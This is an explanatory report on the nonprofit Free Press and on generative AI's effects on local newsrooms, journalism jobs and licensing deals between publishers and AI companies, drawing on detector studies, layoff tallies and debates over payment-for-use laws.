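# Free Press on generative AI, newsrooms and journalism jobs

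## What Free Press is and why it speaks about AI and news

Free Press is a US nonprofit that campaigns on media ownership, internet policy, privacy and local journalism. Robert McChesney, a communication scholar who died in 2025, founded it in 2003 with a small group that included the journalist John Nichols and Josh Silver, later its chief executive. Free Press' *Media Kit* puts its following at 1.4 million activists. In the last few years its staff have begun to comment on generative AI and its effects on the news business. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or audio after training on large collections of existing work.

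Free Press and Free Press Action are legally separate organisations, each with its own board. Free Press is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, which may lobby only within limits. Free Press Action is a 501(c)(4), a category without those limits, and it does the lobbying for and against bills. Free Press' *Staff* lists Craig Aaron, who has led both organisations since 2011, and Jessica J. González, a public-policy lawyer, as co-CEOs. Timothy Karr, who wrote much of the group's work on media owners, is senior director of strategy and communications. Free Press' *Board* lists Victor Pickard, a professor of media policy at the University of Pennsylvania, as chair.

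Neither organisation takes money from business, government or political parties; foundations and individual donors fund their work. This rules out funding from both the publishers who would gain from payments by AI companies and the companies that would make them. The group still isn't neutral about the industry. In *What's in a Name*, Karr writes that a media system in the hands of a few very rich people is "inherently incapable of speaking truth to power".

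Free Press is separate from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the Seattle Times' Save the Free Press initiative, and The Free Press, the opinion site that Bari Weiss founded and Paramount agreed to buy in October 2025.

Free Press staff publish blog posts, press releases and policy papers on its website. They also publish Pressing Issues, a twice-weekly newsletter that began as a trial in July 2025 and opened to the public that September. Julio Ricardo Varela, a journalist who joined Free Press in 2025, edits the newsletter, and Aaron writes for it weekly.

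### Local journalism as a public good

The group's journalism campaigns are based on the economic premise that local reporting is a public good and that a commercial market will pay for too little of it. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily stop people who don't pay from benefiting. A streetlight, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each of them has a reason to let somebody else pay.

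Suppose a reporter sits through a year of council meetings and finds that the town is overpaying a contractor. The council cancels the contract, and every taxpayer saves money, including those who have never bought the paper. The publisher can use a paywall to charge for the article, but it has no way to charge for the saving, so it hires fewer such reporters than the town as a whole would want.

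For most of the twentieth century, advertising hid this problem. Shops and car dealers paid newspapers for their readers' attention, and some of that money paid for reporting on local councils. Congress also gave newspapers cheap postage in 1792 and kept the subsidy going for about 150 years. Steven Waldman, who runs Rebuild Local News, an organisation that develops public policies to support local reporting, estimates in *Community News Is the Key* (2026) that the subsidy was worth about $50 billion a year in today's money at its height. He wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *What Will the Next Era of Public Media Look Like?* (2025) that journalism that holds government to account is a public good, whether a commercial or a nonprofit outlet supplies it.

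Free Press' staff tend to reach a similar conclusion, but they start from who owns the news. Alex Frandsen, its journalism advocacy director, summed up a 2024 panel of journalists as a discussion of how to turn local news away from "profit-chasing and corporate consolidation" and towards what communities need to know. *A View from the Field* (Free Press, 2024) reprinted his summary. Waldman is content for public money to go to a commercial chain as long as the chain uses it to hire reporters, but anyone who thinks the pursuit of profit did much of the damage to local news has reason to be warier of that.

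The premise also supports less than its advocates sometimes claim. It is a good argument for paying a reporter to cover the council, but a poor one for subsidising match reports or restaurant reviews, which readers will buy for themselves. It doesn't establish how much reporting is enough. It also doesn't follow that technology companies, or AI companies in particular, should be the ones to pay, so that claim needs its own reasons.

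### The decline of local news

The number of local journalists in the United States has fallen by about 75 percent since 2002. Waldman's estimate comes from a 2025 study by his organisation, Rebuild Local News, and Muck Rack, a company that keeps a database of journalists. The country had roughly forty local journalists for every 100,000 residents in 2002 and now has about eight (on those rounded numbers the drop is nearer 80 percent). Rebuild Local News has an obvious interest in a large figure, but Waldman notes that separate work at Northwestern University and data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are consistent with it. More than a thousand counties, around a third of the total, have no full-time journalist. Communities with little or no local reporting are usually called news deserts.

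Surviving papers also cover less. The political scientists Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless studied 121 newspapers and found that coverage of local politics shrank by 56 percent between 1999 and 2017. Newspapers are still cutting staff. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 McClatchy, a chain of 30 newspapers, laid off 10 of the 18 reporters and three of the four editors at the Idaho Statesman, leaving a staff of nine. At the chain's paper in Tacoma, Washington, the reporter who covered city hall and the local schools lost their job, and the public-good argument is about posts like that one.

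Most of this decline happened before generative AI was useful to newsrooms, though AI may speed it up. Hayes and Lawless' figures end five years before ChatGPT, and Aaron wrote in the first issue of Pressing Issues that local news was in a "decades-long death spiral". The larger cause was the loss of advertising, which Waldman puts at more than $40 billion a year since 2000.

Researchers have linked the loss of local papers to more corruption, fewer candidates for office, less informed voters and sharper polarisation. Waldman writes that the collapse "is associated with or causes" these things. The hedge is fair because towns that lose their newspaper have often lost employers and residents too, and the effects are hard to separate.

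Then, in the summer of 2025, Congress ended federal funding for public broadcasting. It took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which passed federal funds to public television and radio stations and has since closed. CPB had received $535 million a year, about five times the annual sum committed by Press Forward, the largest philanthropic effort for local news. Around a hundred stations had drawn more than 30 percent of their revenue from CPB. A group of foundations set up a bridge fund to keep the weakest of them on air, and by that August it had raised $26.5 million toward a target of up to $100 million.

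Local reporting lost less than the headline sum. Waldman noted in Columbia Journalism Review that CPB had to spend 75 percent of its funds on television, which does little local reporting, and that only about 608 of some 1,400 public stations covered local news. The loss was still a heavy defeat for Free Press, because defending public media is one of its oldest campaigns. By July 2026 its staff were discussing a replacement, and Mike Rispoli, who heads its journalism work, had moderated a webinar on how to build publicly funded media around community needs now that CPB is gone.

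### Three ways generative AI reaches a newsroom

A language model can turn a press release, a meeting transcript or a table of weather data into a passable story in seconds. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector over 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and classed about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at smaller, local outlets, on topics such as weather and technology, and within certain ownership groups. The detector's maker, Pangram Labs, had staff among the co-authors, and any error in the tool would affect the 9 percent figure. Newer ventures go beyond adding a few AI-written stories to an ordinary paper. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, from December 2026, describes a company whose product lets a one-person newsroom automate its writing, publishing and marketing.

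AI companies also use published articles as training material. To build a model, a company gathers an enormous quantity of text, including news, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. This sends no readers to the publisher, and the company pays nothing unless the two have signed a licensing deal, a private contract for the use of the publisher's work. In September 2026, Kennedy, writing in *Nanopress*, cited a New York Times report of concerns within Microsoft and OpenAI that scraping content amounted to "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

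Waldman expects the first harm to be a loss of visits to newspapers' sites. Someone who wants to know what the council decided last night asks a chatbot, or reads the AI summary above the search results, and doesn't need to open the newspaper's site. The newspaper shows no advertisement and gets no chance to sell a subscription, although its reporter did the work. Waldman says search engines and social networks had already taken much of the value of local reporting in this way, and AI companies are next.

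One product can combine several of these effects. Nanopress produces morning newsletters for more than 70 communities and neighbourhoods around Boston, using software that scrapes the sites of local governments, civic groups and news organisations. The media critic Dan Kennedy considers it the best-intentioned of the recent AI projects he has looked at. Residents may well be better informed as a result. But when an item comes from a newspaper's story, Nanopress gets the reader for reporting that the newspaper paid for.

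AI makes the public-good problem worse. A publisher could never own the facts in a story, only the words, and paywalls worked as well as they did because rivals needed some time and effort to retell the facts. With AI, retelling them takes almost no time or effort, so publishers find it harder to charge for reporting just as demand for it as raw material grows.

Waldman also argues that AI should let the remaining journalists do far more with less, and that AI companies have "a deep financial interest" in paying for local news because chatbots will get local matters wrong without reporters on the ground. The first point is plausible, but the second faces a free-rider problem. A company that pays for a reporter in Tacoma also improves its competitors' answers once the story is out, so each company does best if another one pays. A shared interest like this rarely produces the money by itself,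 which is one reason campaigners look to taxes and laws.

### How much Free Press has published on the subject

Free Press has published little about AI in newsrooms, and nearly all of it is short. In 2024 its senior counsel, Nora Benavidez, sat on two panels. One was about how generative AI changes the way journalism is produced and distributed, and the other was about the ethical duties of newsrooms and AI companies when they gather personal data. The group's own record of each is a couple of sentences long. That August, Common Dreams quoted González, speaking for Free Press Action, as "disappointed" by a deal between California and Google that included an AI accelerator. She objected to the outcome and to the secrecy of the talks. The scornful remark about the accelerator in the same report came from another critic.

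Free Press made its most direct remark on AI and news when the newsletter launched in 2025, complaining of polluted search results and of AI "scrambling how people find trustworthy and accurate content". The remark concerns how readers find news, not whether newsrooms should use AI. Karr's July 2025 report, *A More Perfect Media*, includes a remark on AI-written copy. *Loss Leaders* (González, 2026) accuses technology billionaires of buying media outlets with doubtful returns to shape opinion about their more powerful companies. It mentions AI only in passing, for instance listing "AI slop" among the things that have spoiled the social network X.

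Most of Free Press' work on AI concerns subjects other than news. *Unmasking Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its main page on the technology, covers surveillance, civil rights, the political power of technology companies and the burden data centres put on the places that host them. The page includes a wish for "access to accurate information" but does not mention newsrooms or journalism jobs. The website's menu groups AI with privacy and surveillance and lists journalism under a separate heading.

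The staff's work in 2026 divides in much the same way. The July instalment of Free Press' *A View from the Field* (2026), subtitled "Fighting AI & Strengthening Journalism", covers both kinds of work. The AI items are webinars on who owns and finances data centres, events for a campaign against surveillance, and talks on AI governance and civil rights. The journalism items include visits to the Pennsylvania statehouse to support two bills, one for a fellowship that would place reporters in community newsrooms and one for a civic information consortium, a state-backed body that would give grants for local reporting. No item is about newsrooms using AI. Jenna Ruddock and Benavidez work on technology, while Rispoli, Frandsen and their colleagues work on news.

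Free Press has far more to offer on money, but its most detailed proposal, a tax on targeted advertising, dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Applying that proposal to AI companies is an inference where nobody at Free Press has done so, even if it seems natural.

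## AI-written news and the loss of newsroom jobs

Free Press's closest thing to a position on AI-written news is half a sentence in *A More Perfect Media* (Karr, 2025), a report about media owners. The report mainly explains why large media companies gave way to Donald Trump, and it mentions local newspapers in passing.

Karr begins with newspaper circulation, which Pew Research Center found fell by 40 percent on weekdays and 45 percent on Sundays between 2012 and 2022, counting print and digital together. In 2024, 85 percent of Americans told Pew that local outlets were at least somewhat important to their communities, so Karr doesn't think people lost interest. He blames consolidation, "at least in part". Over two decades, chains and private-equity firms (investment funds that buy companies to resell at a profit) bought up local papers. They merged operations to save money, laid off tens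 of thousands of reporters and production staff, and then filled the pages with syndicated national stories "and even AI-generated copy". Many towns now have no paper, or have a "ghost paper" that still appears but does little reporting of its own.

In this account, owners lay off reporters first and then use AI as one more cheap way to fill pages. Karr therefore recommends stricter limits on ownership, tougher review of mergers and public money for noncommercial news. None of his recommendations deals with AI. Free Press' *Gannett*, a profile of the country's largest newspaper publisher, similarly blames mass layoffs on the chief executive, Mike Reed, who came from private equity, and doesn't mention AI.

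Karr had little evidence for the half-sentence. His notes cite a blog post about merging companies and an article on what researchers learned from the Associated Press (AP) and the BBC, neither of which is a local chain. Better evidence came out three months later.

### How much newspaper text comes from AI

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) divides the 9 percent into 5.2 percent of articles that the detector, Pangram, labelled AI-generated and 3.9 percent that it labelled a mixture of human and machine writing. The researchers can't tell whether software wrote half of a story labelled mixed or polished a few paragraphs.

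False alarms are probably not a serious problem. Pangram's maker reports that it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000, and outside researchers put the rate at eight in 10,000. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than 200 articles in the main sample, where it flagged about 17,000. I worry more about borderline cases. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with only 78 percent of Pangram's AI labels in a test sample, perhaps because the two treat mixed text differently.

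Rates vary by owner, as Karr would expect, but not all large chains have high ones. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media were both above 15 percent, with Boone at 20.9 percent according to Fast Company (2025), while Hearst was below 1 percent. Rates also vary by circulation. The detector flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones, a difference that is as consistent with a shortage of staff as with greedy owners.

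The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of those newspapers. They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Typical errors included made-up quotes and wrong dates.

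### The case for AI in a short-staffed newsroom

Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, thinks AI can save reporters time. In October 2025 he advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", and by mid-January Joshua Newman was doing the job. A reporter gathers the facts and sends in notes, and Newman uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into a draft. He and the reporter then check the draft, especially the quotes, which the software is most likely to get wrong.

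In Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, said reporters were producing as many stories a week as before and had gained an extra day for reporting in the field. One reporter, Hannah Drown, spent time at the kitchen tables of farmers worried about a land deal in rural Lorain County. Quinn says he doesn't want fewer journalists or more stories. The newsroom had already tried AI tools that scraped for news and helped with first drafts, but the tools found so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

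A HuffPost editor said an editor who wanted to take writing out of reporters' work should resign. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but said he hadn't explained how AI improved the journalism. The only evidence for the extra day is the newsroom's own account, which Atassi gave about six weeks into the experiment. She says no AI error has been published, which would be a far better record than Russell and colleagues found elsewhere.

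Quinn doesn't think most of these stories need a label. They carry only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did little more than forward a press release. He compares the chatbot to Microsoft Excel, but I don't find the comparison convincing because a chatbot, unlike a spreadsheet, can invent quotes.

There is also some reason to doubt that the savings will always go to reporting. Cleveland.com belongs to Advance Local. The company's sites have published more than 17,000 articles promoting gambling and prediction markets in under five years, according to a count by the journalist Judd Legum reported in Columbia Journalism Review. Legum's complaint is about the owner's incentives rather than AI, but those incentives will influence what happens to a reporter's spare day. Two months after the row over the rewrite desk, Poynter reported that Cleveland.com had begun posting AI-generated videos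 with a cartoon mascot. In an exchange that Poynter quoted, Quinn defended the videos by saying "we don't have resources to do it any other way".

*AI and the Future of Local News* (Lu 2025) starts from that shortage. Lu wrote it for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank close to the Democratic Party. By her figures, a local reporter covered an average of 3.8 kinds of local government (such as cities, counties and school boards) in 2000 and ten in 2020. She argues that AI is good at the work papers can no longer afford. LocalLens transcribes and summarises public meetings so reporters can look for stories in more of them. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the Boyle Heights Beat used a translation tool to get its coverage to Spanish speakers.

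Lu also has an answer to Karr, although she doesn't address him. A chain owned by a hedge fund can spread the cost of digital specialists over many titles, while an independent paper must pay for its own. Cheap AI narrows that gap, so it could help the kind of outlet Free Press wants more of. But the chains can buy the same software and use it across more pages.

She acknowledges that Gannett withdrew AI-written reports on high-school sports in 2023 after readers mocked them, and that CNET had to correct financial advice written by AI. She hopes AI will help papers take "steps in the right direction", but doesn't promise that it will reverse the decline. Frazier (2026) goes further in *The AI Newsroom*, arguing that news organisations should redesign the gathering, production and delivery of news around AI instead of adding tools to their existing newsrooms.

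Most of Lu's examples help a reporter find or distribute a story, and nothing in Karr's report counts against those uses. The two differ more over what hinders local news. Lu stresses old business models and missing skills, while Karr stresses owners who would keep any money the software saved.

### Contract limits

Quinn's promise not to cut jobs lasts only as long as he and his employer choose to keep it. Journalists' unions want such promises written into contracts that they can enforce.

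In 2025, the NewsGuild-CWA, which represents 27,000 media workers in North America, won a dispute over AI at Politico and E&E News. The contract for its unit of nearly 260 journalists there already included AI safeguards, and the union argued that management had bypassed them by introducing AI tools on its own. The dispute went to arbitration, in which an outside decision-maker settles a claim under the contract. In *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025), the union called the ruling one of the first major US arbitration decisions on AI and journalists' work.

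The union is demanding that newsrooms keep a human in charge and protect jobs, not that they give up AI. Mark Olalde, a ProPublica reporter on his unit's bargaining committee, calls AI a tool that can support journalists' work but can't replace their ethical judgement.

Politico's journalists could win because they had negotiated the safeguards beforehand. Other units are still trying to negotiate theirs. When the NewsGuild announced the ruling, it said Reuters was refusing to agree to strong language on AI. In 2026 the union at the AP said management had ignored its request to bargain over the technology. The small papers where Russell and colleagues found the most AI text are probably also the least likely to have a union contract. A contract also can't replace lost advertising, though it can make a publisher consult its staff before it brings in a chatbot.

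### Lost visits from search

AI can lead to newsroom job losses even when it doesn't write the news, by keeping readers away from news sites. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15 percent when none did. The comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. They may appear more often for simple questions that people would have settled without clicking.

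Visits from Google search to 797 US news sites fell by 38 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat analytics data in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The report cautions that nobody knows how much of the drop is due to AI summaries. Google mostly left them off searches about hard news at that time, so weather pages and horoscopes were more likely to lose visits to the summaries than hard news stories were. Chatbots didn't make up for the drop, since Google search still sent publishers 500 times as many visitors as ChatGPT did.

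A publisher can ask AI companies not to crawl its site, but it may lose visits by doing so. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared publishers that blocked the crawlers with others that hadn't yet done so or never did. Total visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. Some of those visits could have come from bots, but visits by a panel of human users fell by a similar amount, with a wider margin of error.

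### Layoffs that employers or unions link to AI

Charlotte Tobitt keeps a running list of redundancies for the British trade publication Press Gazette. The cuts below come from that list, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), which runs to 21 October.

| Employer | Cuts in 2026 | Employer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scripps (US local television) | 432 jobs by August | AI, automation and centralised roles |
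| GB News (UK television) | Up to 90 proposed | Automated workflows |
| Washington Post | More than 300 journalists | A structure left over from its time as a dominant print paper |
| McClatchy (US local papers) | More than 90, by union estimates | Too little interest from subscribers |
| Associated Press | About 60 by May | Less reliance on newspapers as customers |
| NPR (US public radio) | At least 28 | Lost federal money and changing audience habits |

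Scripps and GB News are the clearest cases of employers saying that software will do work people used to do. Scripps is introducing news broadcasts without anchors in about a dozen markets, using AI to help with the transitions between recorded segments. Even these two employers had other reasons to cut staff. Scripps was centralising jobs, and GB News lost £22 million in the year to May 2025. A chief executive might also rather tell investors about an AI "revolution", as the head of Scripps did, than about a shrinking business.

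In explaining job losses at The Washington Post, executive editor Matt Murray cited a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI, among other factors, Pew Research Center reported. If he is right, AI contributed to those losses indirectly by reducing the newspaper's audience, whether or not it can do any of the work.

The AP and its union disagree about the cause of the agency's job cuts. In April the agency offered buyouts to more than 120 US journalists. About 40 accepted, and in May it laid off another 20. Management said it was moving away from its dependence on US newspapers, and its customers now include OpenAI and Google. In a statement quoted in People's World's *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*, the union accused the agency of shedding experienced staff while it continued to "flirt with artificial intelligence". That is a fair complaint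 about priorities, but it doesn't show that AI took over the work of the people who left. In July the AP planned up to 30 more cuts as it moved photo and video production to India, where other people will do the work.

The yearly totals don't show a surge that began with ChatGPT. Tobitt counted about 6,000 cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023, 3,875 in 2024 and roughly 3,440 in 2025, though she misses many at small outlets. The outplacement firm Challenger counted 2,254 lost US news jobs in the first eleven months of 2025, half as many as the year before. FTVLive's *17,000 Jobs Slashed* (2025) reports that Challenger gave restructuring and consolidation as the main reason, which fits Karr's explanation much better than one that blames chatbots. This year may well be worse, since the BBC alone plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs, but it is doing so because its licence-fee income has fallen.

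In the Reuters Institute survey of 280 news leaders in 51 countries, 67 percent said AI had not yet reduced their staff, 16 percent said it had done so slightly, and 9 percent said it had added roles or costs. The sample isn't representative, and executives have reasons to play down job losses. They also answered before most of the 2026 cuts.

### Separating AI from revenue and ownership

Most of the jobs lost since 2002 disappeared before ChatGPT was released. Employment in the whole US newspaper industry, including printers and sales staff, fell from more than 365,000 in 2006 to 104,290 in 2021, according to figures quoted by Literary Hub. Gannett and GateHouse, the two largest chains, together had about 24,338 US employees at the end of 2018, before they merged. Nieman Lab looked at the next four years of cuts and concluded that no company had done more to shrink local journalism than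 the merged one.

The timing of job losses since ChatGPT appeared doesn't establish their cause, but different causes should produce different patterns of cuts. If software were replacing journalists directly, cuts would fall hardest on work it can do, such as copy-editing and routine rewriting, and papers that adopted AI would cut more than similar papers that didn't. If financial trouble were the cause, cuts would follow losses of advertising and visits whether or not a paper used AI. If owners' decisions were the cause, cuts would be deeper at papers after a sale than at independent papers with similar finances.

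Zhao and Berman come closest to testing for direct replacement. In job advertisements from 30 newspaper publishers, they found no sudden fall in editorial openings after ChatGPT appeared, and editorial jobs made up a growing share of the advertised jobs. This is decent evidence against an early wave of replacement at large publishers, but weak evidence about small papers. A company can also keep advertising some jobs while it cuts others, and the study's main period ends in May 2024, when the models were much weaker.

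In individual cases, the amount of AI text is a poor guide to job losses. Cleveland.com uses AI to draft its stories and created a job to run the system. Hearst's papers had almost no detectable AI text in the summer of 2025, yet that November Hearst planned to close the copy desk at the Dallas Morning News, which it had bought two months earlier, and to outsource page production. The paper's union put the loss at 26 jobs, according to Tobitt's tally for 2025, *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US* (2026). The Dallas cuts look like the pattern Karr describes, but without AI.

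Some AI news also appears in places that had almost no reporters left to replace. Patch, a network of local news sites, sends automated newsletters to 14,000 communities, and Columbia Journalism Review judged them most useful in places with few or no other outlets. The newsletters, like Nanopress, rely heavily on aggregation.

The clearest example of a chain replacing its reporters with AI appears to be false. A blog post titled *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* repeated the story, but its writer later added a correction saying that the source seemed to be an AI-generated newsroom and that some of the papers said to have closed still appeared to exist.

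Gannett, now called USA Today Co, is the best real example for Karr's argument. Poynter reported that the company was using AI to save money alongside a $100 million cost-cutting programme. It told staff when offering buyouts that "static revenue trends" required changes, as quoted in GoLocalProv's *Media Layoffs Are Piling Up*. Weak revenue creates the pressure to cut, Reed decides where the cuts fall, and AI makes it easier to publish with fewer people, so it is hard, and may be impossible, to attribute each lost job to one of the three.

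The best evidence would come from a study that followed the same newspapers over several years and compared their AI text, staffing, revenue and changes of owner. Russell and colleagues measured AI text and Zhao and Berman measured hiring, but neither study linked the two at individual newspapers. Such evidence would help in judging Free Press' remedies, because stricter ownership rules might prevent some of the cuts that follow a takeover but wouldn't bring back readers who get their answers from Google. Independent papers can lose those readers as easily as chains can.

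## Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies

A newspaper can sell an AI company permission to copy and show its articles. OpenAI signed its first such agreement in July 2023, with the Associated Press. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI had also signed with Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France, Prisa Media in Spain and the Financial Times by May 2024. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals by June 2026, 24 of them OpenAI's.

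### What an AI company buys

A contract can cover training, display or both. The AI company wants an archive for training, often decades of articles, and needs today's articles for display. When somebody asks ChatGPT about a court ruling, the software searches for recent stories, feeds them to the model and returns an answer that may quote or link to them.

In May 2024, News Corp, the Murdoch family's publishing company, sold OpenAI access to its current and archived articles. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* put the deal's reported value at $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

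AI companies sometimes pay publishers in more than cash. The Atlantic and Vox Media signed with OpenAI a week after News Corp, and both agreements let the publisher build new products with OpenAI's technology, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Other deals include credits for AI software, which are worth their face value only to a publisher that would have bought the software anyway. Publishers can't use these credits to pay reporters.

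Some contracts replace a fixed fee with a share of revenue or a fee for each use. This suits publishers whose articles are used in many AI answers. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per answer, a newspaper whose stories were used in 100,000 answers a month would earn $12,000 a year, which isn't enough to employ a reporter.

In return, the publisher gives up the right to sue over the uses it has licensed. It also can't remove its articles from a model once the company has trained it on them. A display deal may also reduce visits to the publisher's site, because it improves the chatbot's answers. OpenAI promised The Atlantic and Vox citations and links, but a publisher earns nothing from a link unless someone clicks it.

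Newer deals put more weight on displaying publishers' content in AI products. Digiday's *What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* described the Post's 2025 agreement, which covers ChatGPT's search product, as part of a gradual move towards licensing content for search. In November 2026 Apple agreed with more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, to use their journalism in Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. But Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* found that the 2025 deals typically still included training rights.

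The change could help local papers a little. A small paper's archive adds almost nothing to a model already trained on much of the internet, but the paper may have the only account of last night's council vote. The AI company would have some reason to pay for that account, unless it can get the facts from someone else's rewrite.

Publishers have relied on technology companies' money before, and a five-year contract protects them only until it ends. Google and Facebook spent heavily on news programmes and licences in the last decade. Google then reduced its interest in journalism and Facebook withdrew entirely, Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2025.

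### Free Press's objections to payment-for-use laws

Free Press and its staff don't appear to have taken a public position on AI licensing deals. Their closest work is Free Press Action's long campaign against payment-for-use laws, which make technology platforms pay publishers for carrying or linking to their news. How the campaign's objections apply to AI contracts has to be inferred, and some apply much better than others.

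The federal Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) would have exempted publishers and broadcasters from antitrust rules so they could negotiate jointly with companies such as Google and Facebook. In Free Press Action's *Congress Can't Help Journalism Unless it Confronts the Power of Big Tech* (2021), Craig Aaron dismissed this as "facilitating the transfer of money from Mark Zuckerberg to Rupert Murdoch".

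In *Written Statement for the Record*, González, Aaron and Turner (2021) told a House subcommittee that newspaper revenue had fallen by 39 percent since 2010 after inflation, while broadcast television revenue had risen by 63 percent, so they saw no reason to include broadcasters. They also pointed out that newspapers' advertising revenue had been falling since 2000, before the platforms became powerful. By their account, newspapers' weak bargaining position can't be the only cause of their trouble.

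California's AB 886, the California Journalism Preservation Act, raised the same question of who would benefit. The 2023 version would have taken a percentage of the largest platforms' advertising revenue and divided it among outlets according to how often their content appeared in front of Californians. Free Press Action studied web traffic to the outlets that would qualify and concluded in *Big Media Would Get a Windfall from a California Journalism Bill* that the Murdoch family would gain most, with 14 percent of Meta's California referrals and 10 percent of Alphabet's, while small independent, nonprofit and ethnic outlets would get "crumbs". The group acknowledged that it lacked the data to predict actual payments, so the study is better evidence of relative gains than of dollar amounts.

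This objection also fits AI licensing well. News Corp again has one of the largest reported deals, and private negotiation is in one respect worse for small papers than AB 886 would have been, because a legal formula pays every qualifying outlet at least a little, whereas an AI company can choose not to offer them a deal. Usage fees could also reward volume, as Free Press Action feared AB 886 would when it said the bill would start a "clickbait gold rush".

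Free Press Action's second objection concerns how publishers spend the money. González and colleagues wanted Congress to require recipients of any new revenue to spend it on journalism and reporters' pay, not on dividends, share buybacks or debt. AB 886 seemed to partly meet this demand, since it would have required publishers to spend 70 percent of their fees on journalists and news production. Free Press Action's *A California Bill Would Break the Open Internet & Harm Local News* called the aim commendable but the rule unworkable.

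One problem was that "production and distribution" of news could cover many things besides salaries. The group warned that a publisher might even spend less on journalists and more on AI. That warning was the closest the campaign came to discussing AI in newsrooms.

Better wording would not fix the other problem, which is that publishers could replace their own spending on journalists with the fees. For example, a chain that spends $10 million a year on journalists and receives $1 million in fees could put $700,000 of the fees into salaries, cut its own salary budget by the same amount, and obey the rule without hiring anyone. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) recorded the same worry from publishers, with a hedge fund as the example. To prevent this, a law would have to require publishers to maintain or increase their total spending on reporters.

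The third objection, about links, is much weaker against AI licensing. Free Press Action called AB 886 a link tax and argued that charging companies for linking to articles would damage the open internet. Platforms might also stop linking to news altogether, as Meta did in Canada. But an AI answer can replace a visit to the newspaper's site instead of sending readers there as a link does, and a fee for copying articles leaves everyone free to link to them. Part of the objection still applies, because an AI company that has to pay for a small paper's stories may leave them out of its answers.

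Free Press Action's view of how to divide the money has also been less consistent than its opposition to AB 886. In May 2023 it signed a coalition letter, reproduced in part in Free Press Action's *Local-News Advocates Call on California's State Assembly to Reject the CJPA* (2023). The coalition objected that the bill would reward page views rather than the quality of outlets' work or "the number of journalists they employ". By June 2024 the bill divided the money according to the number of journalists, but Free Press Action was still listed as an opponent.

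The following year it opposed an Oregon bill that would have distributed 90 percent of its money by headcount. In testimony for Free Press Action (2025), Mike Rispoli argued that chains and broadcasters such as Gannett, Sinclair and Nexstar would collect most of it. If Oregon kept the formula, he wanted larger payments for small outlets and a cap on what any one outlet could receive. A cap is a sensible way to limit the share going to large companies, but paying by headcount gives owners a reason to keep reporters, which is close to what the group had asked Congress for in 2021.

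### The case for making AI companies pay

Publishers argue that AI companies profit from work they didn't fund. The California News Publishers Association made the same argument about search and social media platforms when it sponsored AB 886, saying that they enriched their sites with local news while publishers paid for the reporting. The argument is stronger against AI companies, which copy whole articles to build their products and can then use those products to answer readers' questions.

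Journalists' unions supported AB 886 too. The Media Guild of the West, which represents journalists at the Los Angeles Times and other papers, backed it unanimously, according to the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2023). The California Labor Federation gave the best reason in its submission to the Senate committee, which was that journalists win a share of the value they create by bargaining with their employer, so they can't bargain for value that a technology company has already captured. This argument is weaker for a private contract that lacks the bill's spending rule.

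Google disputes how much it owes publishers. It told the committee that news accounted for under 2 percent of searches in 2022 and that it showed no advertisements on most searches. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, urges publishers to work out what their journalism contributes at each stage of generative AI, from building the underlying models to answering questions with live search. A count of searches would not measure this. An old investigation might help to train a model, for instance, while a report on a road closure is useful only in search, and only for a day.

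Publishers can't set a price for their work until they know what an AI company has taken and how often the company uses it. Radsch therefore wants governments to require access to data and transparency about AI systems, and to enforce intellectual property rights. In a passage quoted by the Taipei Times (2024), she wrote that "secretive deals with the largest or most influential news outlets" can't replace public policy.

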